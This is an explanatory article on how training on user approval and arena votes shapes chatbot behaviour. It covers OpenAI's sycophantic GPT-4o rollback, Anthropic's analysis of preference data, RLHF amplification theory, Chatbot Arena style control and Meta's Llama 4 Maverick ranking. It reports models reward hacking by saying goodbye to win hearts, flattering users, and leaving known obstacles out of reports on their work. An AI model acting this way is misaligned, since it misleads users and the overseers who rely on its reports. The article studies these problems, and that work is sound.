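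The models learned to say goodbye too often because users tended to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. In one sample, a user greeted the chatbot and it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Han and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the model raises its score by exploiting a superficial feature of well-liked responses. They saw obvious cases only in the aggressive version, but "bye" had already become almost three times as common in the moderate one. Both versions asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

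HH seems to have had nearly the opposite habit, since OpenAI's testers found it too eager to keep people talking. A plausible reason is that hearts tended to mark the end of a conversation, whereas HH won a test in which daily return counted in its favour. Knowing that an assistant was trained on user feedback is therefore not enough to predict what it will pick up, because that depends on how and when people give the feedback.

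The study did not measure whether the models agreed with false beliefs, so it does not directly confirm OpenAI's diagnosis. But it provides causal evidence that giving more weight to users' approval can change a model's tone and reduce its helpfulness. The version with the worst habits also ranked first in the study's A/B test, as OpenAI's test had favoured HH. Han and colleagues found the goodbyes by reading responses. They recommend using the Love score to approve releases only alongside separate checks for helpfulness, factuality and safety.

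In their paper, a reward model trained on separate approvals and rejections from a public dataset predicted preferences with only a 3% drop in accuracy compared with one trained on pairs, which is encouraging for developers who want to learn from single-response feedback. But the researchers made those labels by splitting up existing comparisons, so each "approval" came from someone who had seen an alternative, which probably made the labels more informative than real thumbs and hearts.

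### OpenAI's remedies

OpenAI's most important promise was to treat behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch. It committed to doing so based on proxy measurements or testers' judgement, even when the A/B results look good. Under this rule, the Model Behavior team's objection could have stopped HH. However, OpenAI did not specify how many testers must object or who decides when they disagree.

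OpenAI has since made some behavioural tests binding. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released that September, describes alignment evaluations that a model must pass before staff can use it widely inside the company. The card presents them mainly as a way to prevent a very capable model from taking harmful actions, which is a different concern from a chatbot praising bad ideas.

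OpenAI also planned an opt-in "alpha" phase in which volunteers could try some models before release. These volunteers would not represent the public, but that could be useful because ordinary users in the A/B test had liked HH, while the most vocal users hated it as soon as it came out. People who volunteer to give feedback are probably more like the vocal users. They might have spotted the flattery early, though they could also object to a warmth that most people enjoy.

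In its first statement, OpenAI had promised to give heavy weight to "long-term user satisfaction". Whether this helps depends on how OpenAI measures it. Daily return covers a longer period than a click on a single response, but HH did well on that too. The pressure that favoured HH also continued. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

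Sycophancy evaluations address the gap most directly because they measure sycophancy itself. Fortune (2025) reported that experts doubted there was an easy fix. One expected targeted changes to bring only small improvements unless companies changed how they develop and train models. OpenAI did change its training for the next major model.

### Sycophancy scores for GPT-5 and later models

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the new approach. The company took conversations typical of ChatGPT, scored the model's responses for sycophancy, and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test prompts, where a lower score is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's quick model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests on real traffic, the quick model gave sycophantic responses 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying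 users.

These improvements are large, but the test scores should be read with caution. If OpenAI used the same kind of scoring for training and testing, a model could learn to avoid the flattery the scorer detects and keep subtler forms. The results from real traffic are more persuasive because the prompts were not fixed in advance, though those results may depend on the same scorer. OpenAI also reports only the relative fall, so readers cannot tell how common sycophancy was before.

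Some users called GPT-5 colder than GPT-4o and felt that they had lost a friend. OpenAI later let people choose among personalities such as "candid" and "friendly". Fortune (2026) reported protests when OpenAI prepared to retire GPT-4o, which 0.1% of ChatGPT users, or perhaps 100,000 people, still used every day. These users had chosen to stay with the older model, so their reaction is little evidence of what most people prefer. It does show that a company can lose some of its most attached customers when it reduces sycophancy, particularly if the new model is also less warm.

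OpenAI's reports on its 2026 models give sycophancy less prominence. The contents list of *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's August safety report on ChatGPT's new default models, has no section on it. The report does cover emotional reliance, which it tests with long simulated conversations designed to provoke bad responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, the larger of the two models, complied with OpenAI's policy in 96.1% of its replies, compared with 98.9% for its predecessor. OpenAI considers these results largely comparable and saw no increase in noncompliant replies to real users. A model that avoids encouraging dependence can still be sycophantic, for example by overpraising a business plan.

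Sycophancy is not among the seven main safety points at the start of the GPT-6 Astra card, or among the seven from OpenAI's November report that Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. One of the November points, on candour, is that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. There is also little outside evidence. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an independent audit of chatbots published in April, notes how little anyone knows about their behaviour across hundreds of millions of users.

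## Agreement with the user in Anthropic's comparison data

After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI wrote that user feedback can favour agreeable responses, but didn't say by how much. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistants, had already tried to measure this preference in a large set of side-by-side comparisons. Their study, released in October 2023, was the first detailed look at what makes a response win such comparisons.

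"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" (2023) began by testing five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user credited a John Donne poem to Sylvia Plath, assistants often repeated the error even if they could name Donne when asked. Those models are long obsolete, but the comparison data is still public, and researchers were still arguing in 2026 about what it shows.

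### What won the comparisons

The dataset, hh-rlhf, dates from 2022 and holds about 169,000 pairs of responses. The "hh" stands for helpful and harmless. In the helpfulness part, paid crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two responses. Sharma and colleagues drew 15,000 pairs from that part.

The data does not include the raters' reasons. The researchers therefore had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each pair on 23 features, with questions such as which was more truthful, which was more polite, and which agreed better with the beliefs and preferences the user had expressed. GPT-4 could also answer that the two were about equal. Each answer became a number φ: +1 if response A had more of the feature, −1 if response B did, and 0 for a tie. A logistic regression then predicted the rater's choice:

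`P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)`

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the difference in scores broken down into features. Each weight α estimates how much one feature counts when the two responses are equal in all the others. Using only a short list of features, the regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices on pairs not used to fit it. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data and given the full text, correctly predicted about 72%.

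No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%. Matching the user's beliefs was among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also raised a response's chance of winning. Agreement with the user stayed near the top when the regression was refitted without a sixth of the data or without one of the other features, though an authoritative tone sometimes ranked higher.

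Two details of the method probably inflate the result for agreement. The researchers measured agreement with stated and with implied beliefs separately, found the two estimates hard to disentangle, and reported their combined effect, which gives agreement an advantage over features measured once. The question put to GPT-4 covered preferences as well as beliefs, so a response that gives a vegetarian a vegetarian recipe would count as agreeing better with the user, even though it isn't sycophantic.

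### Correct answers against convincing false ones

Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty, based on the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. "Money is the only form of wealth" is among the easiest, and the belief that the sun looks yellow from space is among the hardest. In each test, a user states the misconception and asks for a comment. The possible responses are a bare denial ("I don't think that's right"), a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive paragraph that agrees with the user.

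The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the persuasive falsehood above the bare denial 95% of the time. This result is less alarming because a bare denial is a poor answer. When the correction included an explanation, the falsehood usually scored lower, but at the hardest level it scored higher 45% of the time.

People did somewhat better. For each pair, five crowdworkers chose between a correction with an explanation and a falsehood, without looking anything up. They mostly chose the correction, but less reliably as the difficulty rose, and at the hardest level the average worker picked the falsehood more than 35% of the time. Taking the majority of the five votes reduced these errors but did not eliminate them.

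The workers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so their errors show that they could be fooled, not that people like hearing their own views confirmed. The comparison was also uneven, because a model wrote the falsehoods under instructions to deceive subtly, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts at each. This imitates a very capable flatterer, which is a reasonable concern, but the rates do not apply to ordinary pairs of responses. Some of the hardest "misconceptions" are also debatable, such as the claim that the Weight Watchers programme is sensible and long-standing.

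### Optimising against the reward model

If raters and reward models sometimes favour sycophancy, training on the scores should produce more of it. Sharma and colleagues tested this by measuring three kinds of sycophancy. Feedback sycophancy is judging a text more kindly because the user likes it, answer sycophancy is changing an answer to fit the user's suggestion, and mimicry is repeating a user's mistake, as with the Donne poem.

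The researchers first used best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N responses and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. This requires no retraining, and a larger N selects more strongly for a high score. They also measured sycophancy during the reinforcement learning of Claude 2 and of an older 52-billion-parameter assistant, which had a different reward model.

| Kind of sycophancy | Best of up to 32 responses, Claude 2's reward model | Reinforcement learning, Claude 2 | Reinforcement learning, older assistant |
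|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Rose | Rose | Rose |
| Answer | Fell | Little change | Rose |
| Mimicry | Fell | Rose | No clear trend |

Only feedback sycophancy rose every time. It is also the kind in which flattery is penalized least, since praise such as "this is a strong argument" is rarely plainly false, whereas a wrong answer to a factual question can lose points for truthfulness.

The researchers then gave the same reward model a preface in which the user asks for truthful responses and the assistant agrees. Best-of-N sampling with this version produced consistently less sycophantic responses. Sampling with the ordinary reward model had therefore missed more candid responses that were available, even where it reduced sycophancy overall.

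Claude 2's reward model was trained partly on crowdworkers' comparisons from hh-rlhf, but an AI judged harmlessness. The experiments test the whole reward model, so they cannot isolate the effect of the crowdworkers' choices.

### Later analyses of the same data

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, April 2026) analysed the whole of hh-rlhf and found that simple features of style barely distinguished chosen responses from rejected ones. Chosen responses were on average 2.87 words longer. Being chosen had a correlation of 0.017 with positive sentiment and −0.007 with markers of politeness, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect positive one. A correlation of 0.017 accounts for about 0.03% of the variation in which response was chosen.

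This is compatible with the earlier finding because Oprea and Bâra did not measure agreement with the user. A response can curtly confirm a false belief or politely correct it. They also pooled the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, in which raters were looking for different things, so opposite preferences could cancel out. But their figures are evidence against the idea that these crowdworkers simply rewarded pleasant language. If assistants trained on such data became effusive, the cause must be combinations of features or another part of the training.

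Oprea and Bâra favour combining a reward model with other measurements. When they gave their best reward model four extra measurements (length, toxicity, refusals and similarity to the prompt), its accuracy rose from 72% to 83%, although most of these measurements hardly differed between chosen and rejected responses. The gain is surprisingly large for such weak signals, and others need to confirm it.

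*From Preference Data to Personalization*, an October 2026 Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, examines agreement itself and points out that agreeing with a user who is right is good service. The researchers had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each response endorsed it. Its verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched those of human judges about 92% of the time. The table shows the share of pairs in which the preferred response agreed more with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less, in percentage points.

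| User's claim | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In hh-rlhf, Anthropic's comparison dataset, the two responses agreed with the user equally in 39.6% of pairs. In the rest, raters chose the response that agreed more 59% of the time.

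Much of this preference is harmless, because the crowdworkers favoured agreement strongly when the user was right and weakly when the user's moral claim was wrong. But they favoured it as much on contested moral questions as on valid facts, even though a candid assistant would often give the other side of such questions. Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement most when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, which is close to what people fear from sycophancy.

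Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weakens the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because raters generally prefer agreement. But they add that a model trained on many examples where agreement was deserved may learn that agreement itself earns reward, and so agree even when the user is wrong. They did not train a model on the comparisons to test this.

### How people rate advice that takes their side

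In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied people who had something at stake, unlike the crowdworkers in the misconception test. In one experiment, 800 participants each recalled a real conflict with another person and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot. About half, chosen at random, talked to a chatbot that tended to endorse what they had done, about as often as commercial assistants did, and the rest talked to one that did not. In another experiment, 804 people read a single response to an invented conflict and rated it from the point of view of the person asking.

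In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality, or roughly half a point on a seven-point scale. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. But the sycophantic advice was probably worse for them. After the live chats, participants with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves as 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The version that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026 reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in all.

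Each participant saw only one kind of response, as in an A/B test. Participants who saw both might have found the flattery insincere or the tactful correction cold, so the 9% cannot be converted into a rate at which flattery would win a side-by-side comparison. The experiments still show that people may reward an assistant for taking their side even when this makes them less inclined to mend a quarrel.

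According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues also examined recorded comparisons and found slightly more flattery and validation in preferred than in rejected responses across four datasets.

### From a mild preference to a sycophantic assistant

Small differences in the data can still have large effects. Suppose agreement raises a response's chance of winning from 50% to 56%, all else being equal. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, agreement then adds 0.24 to the response's score. If training reached its optimum with β at 0.1, the value Meta used for Llama 3, it would multiply the odds of an agreeing response by about 11. A model that had agreed in 10% of its responses would then agree in 55%.

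This calculation assumes "all else being equal", which isn't true when the user is wrong. An agreeing response is then also less truthful, and raters reward truthfulness too. If the two effects were the same size, they would cancel, and training would not change how often the assistant agrees with users who are wrong.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out exactly when agreement gains. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and let p be the share of the starting model's responses that agree with it. In the notation used for ideal training, the change is:

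`change in agreement = p · (1 − p) · (m_agree − m_correct) / m_all`

Here m_agree is the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing responses, m_correct is the same average over the rest, and m_all is the average over all responses. Agreement increases if m_agree is larger than m_correct and decreases if it is smaller. The factor p · (1 − p) is close to zero for a model that almost never agrees with the mistake, so its rate of agreement changes little.

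With gentle training (a large β), the result depends on which group has the higher average score, but with strong training a few exceptional responses can determine it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of the starting model's responses agree with a mistake. Nine in ten of these score 0 and the rest, which are unusually charming, score 3, while every correction scores 0.5. The corrections have the higher average, 0.5 against 0.3, so with β at 10 agreement falls slightly, to 19.8%, but with β at 1 it rises to 31%.

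Training on raters' choices can make a model agree with users less even when the raters somewhat prefer agreement. Shapira and colleagues prove that, if the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices, agreeing responses get the higher average score exactly when the log-odds of choosing them over corrections are positive on average. Log-odds give great weight to lopsided results. If raters pick the agreeing response 58% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 2% of the time in the tenth, where agreeing is absurd, they choose agreement 52% of the time overall. Yet the average log-odds are slightly negative, so light training would make the model agree less.

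Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests or insists on a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 corrective responses and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Best-of-N sampling increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. A model tuned with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than it had been before that stage.

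These results are good evidence that optimisation can amplify a bias in the scores, but weaker evidence about where the bias comes from, because the experiment starts with reward models that are already trained. The argument that the bias comes from the raters depends on the proof, which assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can fit any pattern.

Some sycophancy comes from sources other than the comparison data. Sharma and colleagues found it in Claude 2 at the start of reinforcement learning, and concluded that the earlier training on text and example answers probably contributed. They also argue that a reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy would have trained it out, which did not happen. On that evidence, the comparisons may have failed to correct existing sycophancy as much as they created it.

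AI-written grading rules are another possible source. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write rules for rewarding "supportiveness", the rules rewarded validating users' views and penalised challenging them. The researchers trained a small Llama model on such rules for 20 values, chosen because they seemed likely to cause problems. It agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% when the rules favoured the opposite values. Even without further training, placing a short profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. An assistant's memory of its user can therefore bring out sycophancy that a test without a profile would miss.

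The choice of raters may also matter. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that comparisons produce more sycophantic models when people judge responses to their own prompts, as they do in ChatGPT and on Chatbot Arena. Chatbot Arena's voters strongly prefer agreement with invalid moral claims, which fits the conjecture, but the three datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions. To test the conjecture directly, researchers could show the same pairs of responses to the people who wrote the prompts and to independent raters, then train a model on each group's choices.

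## Arena votes: measuring how much style decides

Agreeing with the user is one of several things that can win a vote on Chatbot Arena. In August 2024, the site's operators estimated how strongly length and formatting were associated with winning, and used the estimates to publish a second ranking that removed the effects of style they could measure. Several well-known models placed much higher or lower in the second ranking than in the original.

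### How the site collects votes

Chatbot Arena grew out of a PhD project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena. Visitors vote on two anonymous responses. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts towards the ranking only if the visitor casts it before seeing the models' names. Visitors can also compare two models they choose by name, but Arena keeps those votes for research. On 22 November, Arena (2026) listed 427 models and 9,241,799 votes in its text ranking.

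After voting, a visitor can continue the same conversation with two new models drawn by the site. Both receive the winning response as part of the history or, after a tie, the earlier response from their own side. In an analysis of its votes from that spring and summer, LMArena (2025) reported that about 70% were the first in their conversation, though one session had run to 118 votes. The history affects which model wins, so a later vote partly measures how well a model continues a conversation that another model began. Google's Gemini models did worse in later votes, but the drop was smaller when another Gemini model had written the previous answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better in later votes.

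According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena limits how often the same prompt can count, which removes about 10% of votes, and drops conversations in which the user tries to find out which model is answering (less than 4%). It also removes votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns. These filters catch careless or rigged votes but don't correct for a sincere preference for long or attractively formatted answers.

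### Style control, step by step

The ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking gives each model a single strength score, β, which reflects everything that wins votes. A terse model that is usually right can therefore score the same as one that makes more mistakes but writes long, attractive answers. Style control tries to separate the effect of style on votes from the effect of content. The method comes from *Does style matter?*, an August 2024 post by LMSYS, the research group that ran the site at the time.

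For each vote, the researchers count four things in both responses: tokens, Markdown headers, bold passages and lists. They turn each count into a relative difference:

`z = (count_A − count_B) / (count_A + count_B)`

Responses of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, which few readers would notice. Responses of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33, although the gap is again 20 tokens. The researchers then standardise the differences, so that a z of 1 means one standard deviation, roughly the size of an ordinary gap between two responses on the site. The standardised differences enter the formula beside the models' strengths:

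`P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β_A − β_B + γ_length·z_length + γ_headers·z_headers + γ_bold·z_bold + γ_lists·z_lists)`

The regression estimates β and γ together from the recorded votes. Because β already accounts for how often a model wins in general, the length coefficient γ_length depends on how a model's results vary from one vote to the next. It is positive if models tend to win more often than usual when their response is longer than usual relative to the other one. The adjusted ranking orders the models by β alone, as if the two responses always matched in length and formatting. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a very similar method.

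The length coefficient in August 2024 was 0.249. If models A and B are equally strong, and A's response is one standard deviation longer but has the same amount of formatting, the formula gives sigmoid(0.249), so A wins 56.2% of the time instead of 50%. If A would otherwise win 40% of the time, the same extra length would raise that to 46%.

LMSYS does not report the size of the standard deviation. If it were 0.3 (an invented figure), a 650-token response would be one standard deviation longer than a 350-token response. A response three times as long as the other would be 1.67 standard deviations longer and would win 60% of the time.

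Six percentage points can change a model's rank because the leading models are close together. Arena uses a chess-style scale on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. On that scale, a coefficient of 0.249 adds about 43 points to the score of a model whose responses are always one standard deviation longer than its rivals'. In November 2026, only 34 points separated first place from fifteenth on Arena's text ranking.

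### The results of August 2024

LMSYS fitted the regression with all four features, with formatting alone and with length alone.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length mattered far more than formatting. Adding length to the regression cut the coefficient for lists from 0.111 to 0.031. Long responses usually contain more lists, so much of the apparent effect of lists came from length, or from something else that goes with length. At 0.031, one standard deviation more lists raises a response's chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to 50.8%.

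The next table gives the ranks of five models before and after each adjustment. Models can share a rank when the votes do not separate them clearly.

| Model | Unadjusted | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

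GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini are small, cheap models that had ranked level with much larger ones in the unadjusted votes. Claude 3 Opus gained mostly from the adjustment for formatting. On hard prompts, which LMSYS ranked separately, GPT-4o mini fell from 4th to 11th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 2nd to a tie for 1st. LMSYS wrote that Llama 3.1 405B also rose substantially, but LMSYS's own figures show no change overall and a move from 4th to 3rd on hard prompts.

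The ChatGPT version of GPT-4o ranked first before and after every adjustment. According to the Wall Street Journal's sources, OpenAI had trained GPT-4o heavily on users' choices. If that training had mainly taught it to write longer answers with more formatting, style control would probably have lowered its rank. It may instead have learned something more useful, or a warmth that none of the four counts measures.

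### Adding tone and emojis

Formatting features such as headers don't capture how enthusiastic a response is. In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added tone and emojis to the regression. They had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sort each model's side of a conversation into one of five tones and told it to ignore what the user had written. "Very positive" covered responses that were extremely enthusiastic, highly encouraging or very cheerful. They then ran the regression twice, once with every feature and once with only tone and emojis.

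| Feature | All features | Tone and emojis only |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.2381 | – |
| Markdown headers | 0.0290 | – |
| Markdown lists | 0.0201 | – |
| Markdown bold | 0.0135 | – |
| Number of emojis | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |

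Length still has by far the largest effect. Voters slightly favoured cheerful responses and slightly disfavoured neutral and mildly negative ones. The post does not explain how the tone labels are scaled, so their coefficients don't convert exactly into probabilities. The emoji coefficient is slightly negative, so emojis do not seem to have won votes by themselves.

The effect of tone looks much larger in the raw win rates. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. A developer who relied on these rates alone would overestimate how much a cheerful tone helps, because they also reflect every other difference between the responses. Chen and colleagues remark that recent models seem more expressive than their predecessors, and recent models also tend to be better. Enthusiastic responses may also be longer, which would explain why the coefficient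 for a very positive tone is larger when the regression leaves out length and formatting.

Very negative responses also did surprisingly well, beating mildly negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54%. The researchers think this comes from people who ask a chatbot to make fun of them and like it when it does. In those conversations, the user asked for the insulting tone, so a regression that treats tone as separate from content will misjudge it. The labels describe only mood, so they don't measure sycophancy.

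After the researchers controlled for length, formatting, tone and emojis together, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose noticeably. xAI's Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which both had a showier style, fell.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In early April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model anyone could download. Willison's *Initial impressions of Llama 4* reported that it ranked second on LMArena, just behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, but he then added a correction because the ranked model was not the one Meta had released. Meta's announcement had attributed the score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version".

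LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles, with prompts, responses and votes. In these battles, the model wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April, LMArena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena promised to update its policies and add the downloadable version.

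Meta did not dispute that the models differed. According to AI News, a spokesperson told TechCrunch that the experimental model was a "chat optimized version" that also performed well on LMArena, and that Meta tried out many variants. LMArena's rules had not specifically forbidden customised models, and Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the model's name. But heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Meta gave no indication that the result did not apply to the model people could download.

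The downloadable version came 32nd when LMArena added it. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* notes that it ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time. By November 2026 it had fallen to 260th, partly because LMArena had added many newer models.

Two versions of one model thus finished thirty places apart, and voters preferred the experimental one, which Meta had tuned for conversation. Part of its success was associated with measurable style, since it did less well when Chen and colleagues adjusted for style and tone. But the whole gap can't be attributed to emojis and bold type, because Meta has not published how it trained the experimental version, which may also have understood requests better or given fuller answers.

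A developer can also benefit from voters' tastes without training on them, by entering many variants and keeping the most popular. Research from Cohere, a competing AI developer, found as many as 27 Meta models in private testing on the site in a single month. If 27 variants are equally good and each score has a standard error of 5 points, the luckiest will score about 10 points too high. If the variants differ in manner, choosing the top scorer also selects the manner voters like best.

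LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* states that any developer could test as many variants as it had capacity for, and that the site had always published results only for publicly available models. The ranking of the experimental Maverick is hard to reconcile with the second claim. Arena's current policy, of 30 April (Arena, 2026), is stricter and requires developers to confirm in writing that a model tested before release is identical to the one they intend to release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

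### Bold type and vocabulary in French votes

The French government's arena allows a check on these findings with a different public and language. Users need no account and are not paid, and schools and universities use the site widely, according to *compar:IA*. In autumn 2026, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent analysed 137,293 votes from French-language conversations, excluding ties, in *What Wins a Vote?*. Zilinskas works on the platform.

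In about 11% of these conversations, the visitor kept chatting after voting, so the researchers reconstructed the text each voter had seen when voting and measured only that. They measured the text's length, five kinds of formatting, and language features such as readability, sentence length and variety of vocabulary.

Zilinskas and colleagues measured vocabulary variety mainly with the moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR). It takes a 50-word window, moves it through the text one word at a time, and averages the share of different words in each window. A window with 40 different words scores 0.8. Dividing the number of different words in the whole text by its total word count gives longer texts lower scores, because they repeat more words. MATTR was almost unrelated to length in these votes.

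The regression is like Arena's, except that it uses the raw difference between two responses instead of the relative difference. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts the same whether the responses are short or long, and the coefficients are not comparable with Arena's. The table shows how much the odds of winning rise when each feature increases by one standard deviation.

| Feature | Alone | With the other formatting | With length and language too |
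|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emojis | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Variety of vocabulary (MATTR) | – | – | +16.8% |

These are changes in odds, which look bigger than the corresponding changes in probability. In an otherwise even contest, a 16.8% increase in the odds raises the chance of winning from 50% to 53.9%, and an 11.0% increase raises it to 52.6%.

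Bold type and varied vocabulary were the two correlates of winning whose estimates changed least when the researchers altered the regression. The estimate for lists shrank almost to zero, as it had at LMSYS. Varied vocabulary was still an advantage when the researchers left out common function words (+11.7%) or capitalised words (+13.3%), so names alone do not explain it. The advantage may not reflect eloquence, since an answer full of precise technical terms also scores high for variety.

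Extra length helped more when the answers were short. When they were shorter than the median, one standard deviation more length raised the odds of winning by 44.6%, compared with 6.3% when they were longer. This fits the idea that short answers often leave out something the reader wanted.

The advantage of bold type was also smaller in longer conversations. It was 15.8% when visitors voted after one message and 3.1% after several, while the advantage of varied vocabulary hardly changed. Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that bold type may help people orient themselves when they have little else to guide them. But visitors choose whether to continue, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

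Individual votes are still hard to predict from style. The regression with formatting alone matched 63.5% of the votes it was fitted to, and adding length and language raised this to 64.2%. Yet the full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten ranks. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, dropped 48 places, and GPT-5.3, which is more concise, climbed 43. So many models are nearly tied that a small correction, applied across thousands of votes, can move a model past dozens of others.

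### Do adjusted rankings measure ability better?

If style merely distracts voters, removing its effect should bring a ranking closer to rankings from tests where style doesn't affect the score. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this against seven benchmarks using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings put the models in the same order and 0 when they show no tendency to agree or disagree.

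| Benchmark | Models in both rankings | Unadjusted | Adjusted for formatting | Fully adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (broad ability) | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |

Adjusting the ranking for formatting made it agree slightly less with all seven benchmarks. The full adjustment reduced agreement on six, and the seventh comparison included only ten models. The samples are small, and every difference the formatting adjustment made could be due to chance. But the results don't support the claim that style control uncovers ability.

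They don't refute it either, because the models that style control moves furthest are largely missing from the comparison. On the site's live ranking in July 2026, turning style control on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. Many people would find the order with style control more believable, but neither model appears in the version of the Epoch index that the researchers used. LMSYS's 2024 adjustment was appealing for the same reason. LMSYS began its post by asking why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low when people's experience suggested otherwise, and the adjustment moved both in the expected direction. That is a reason to take the method seriously, but those expectations may have been wrong, and benchmarks leave out much of what people want from everyday chat.

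### Misled or better served?

A user may pick the recipe in numbered steps because it is easier to cook from, or only because it looks more professional. Either way, the vote contributes the same amount to the coefficient. Style control therefore corrects an error if the list misled the voter, but removes deserved credit if the list made the answer better.

LMSYS conceded in 2024 that a regression with no measure of correctness attributes to length part of the advantage a response gains from being right. Its example was a response that reasons step by step, which makes it both longer and more likely to be right.

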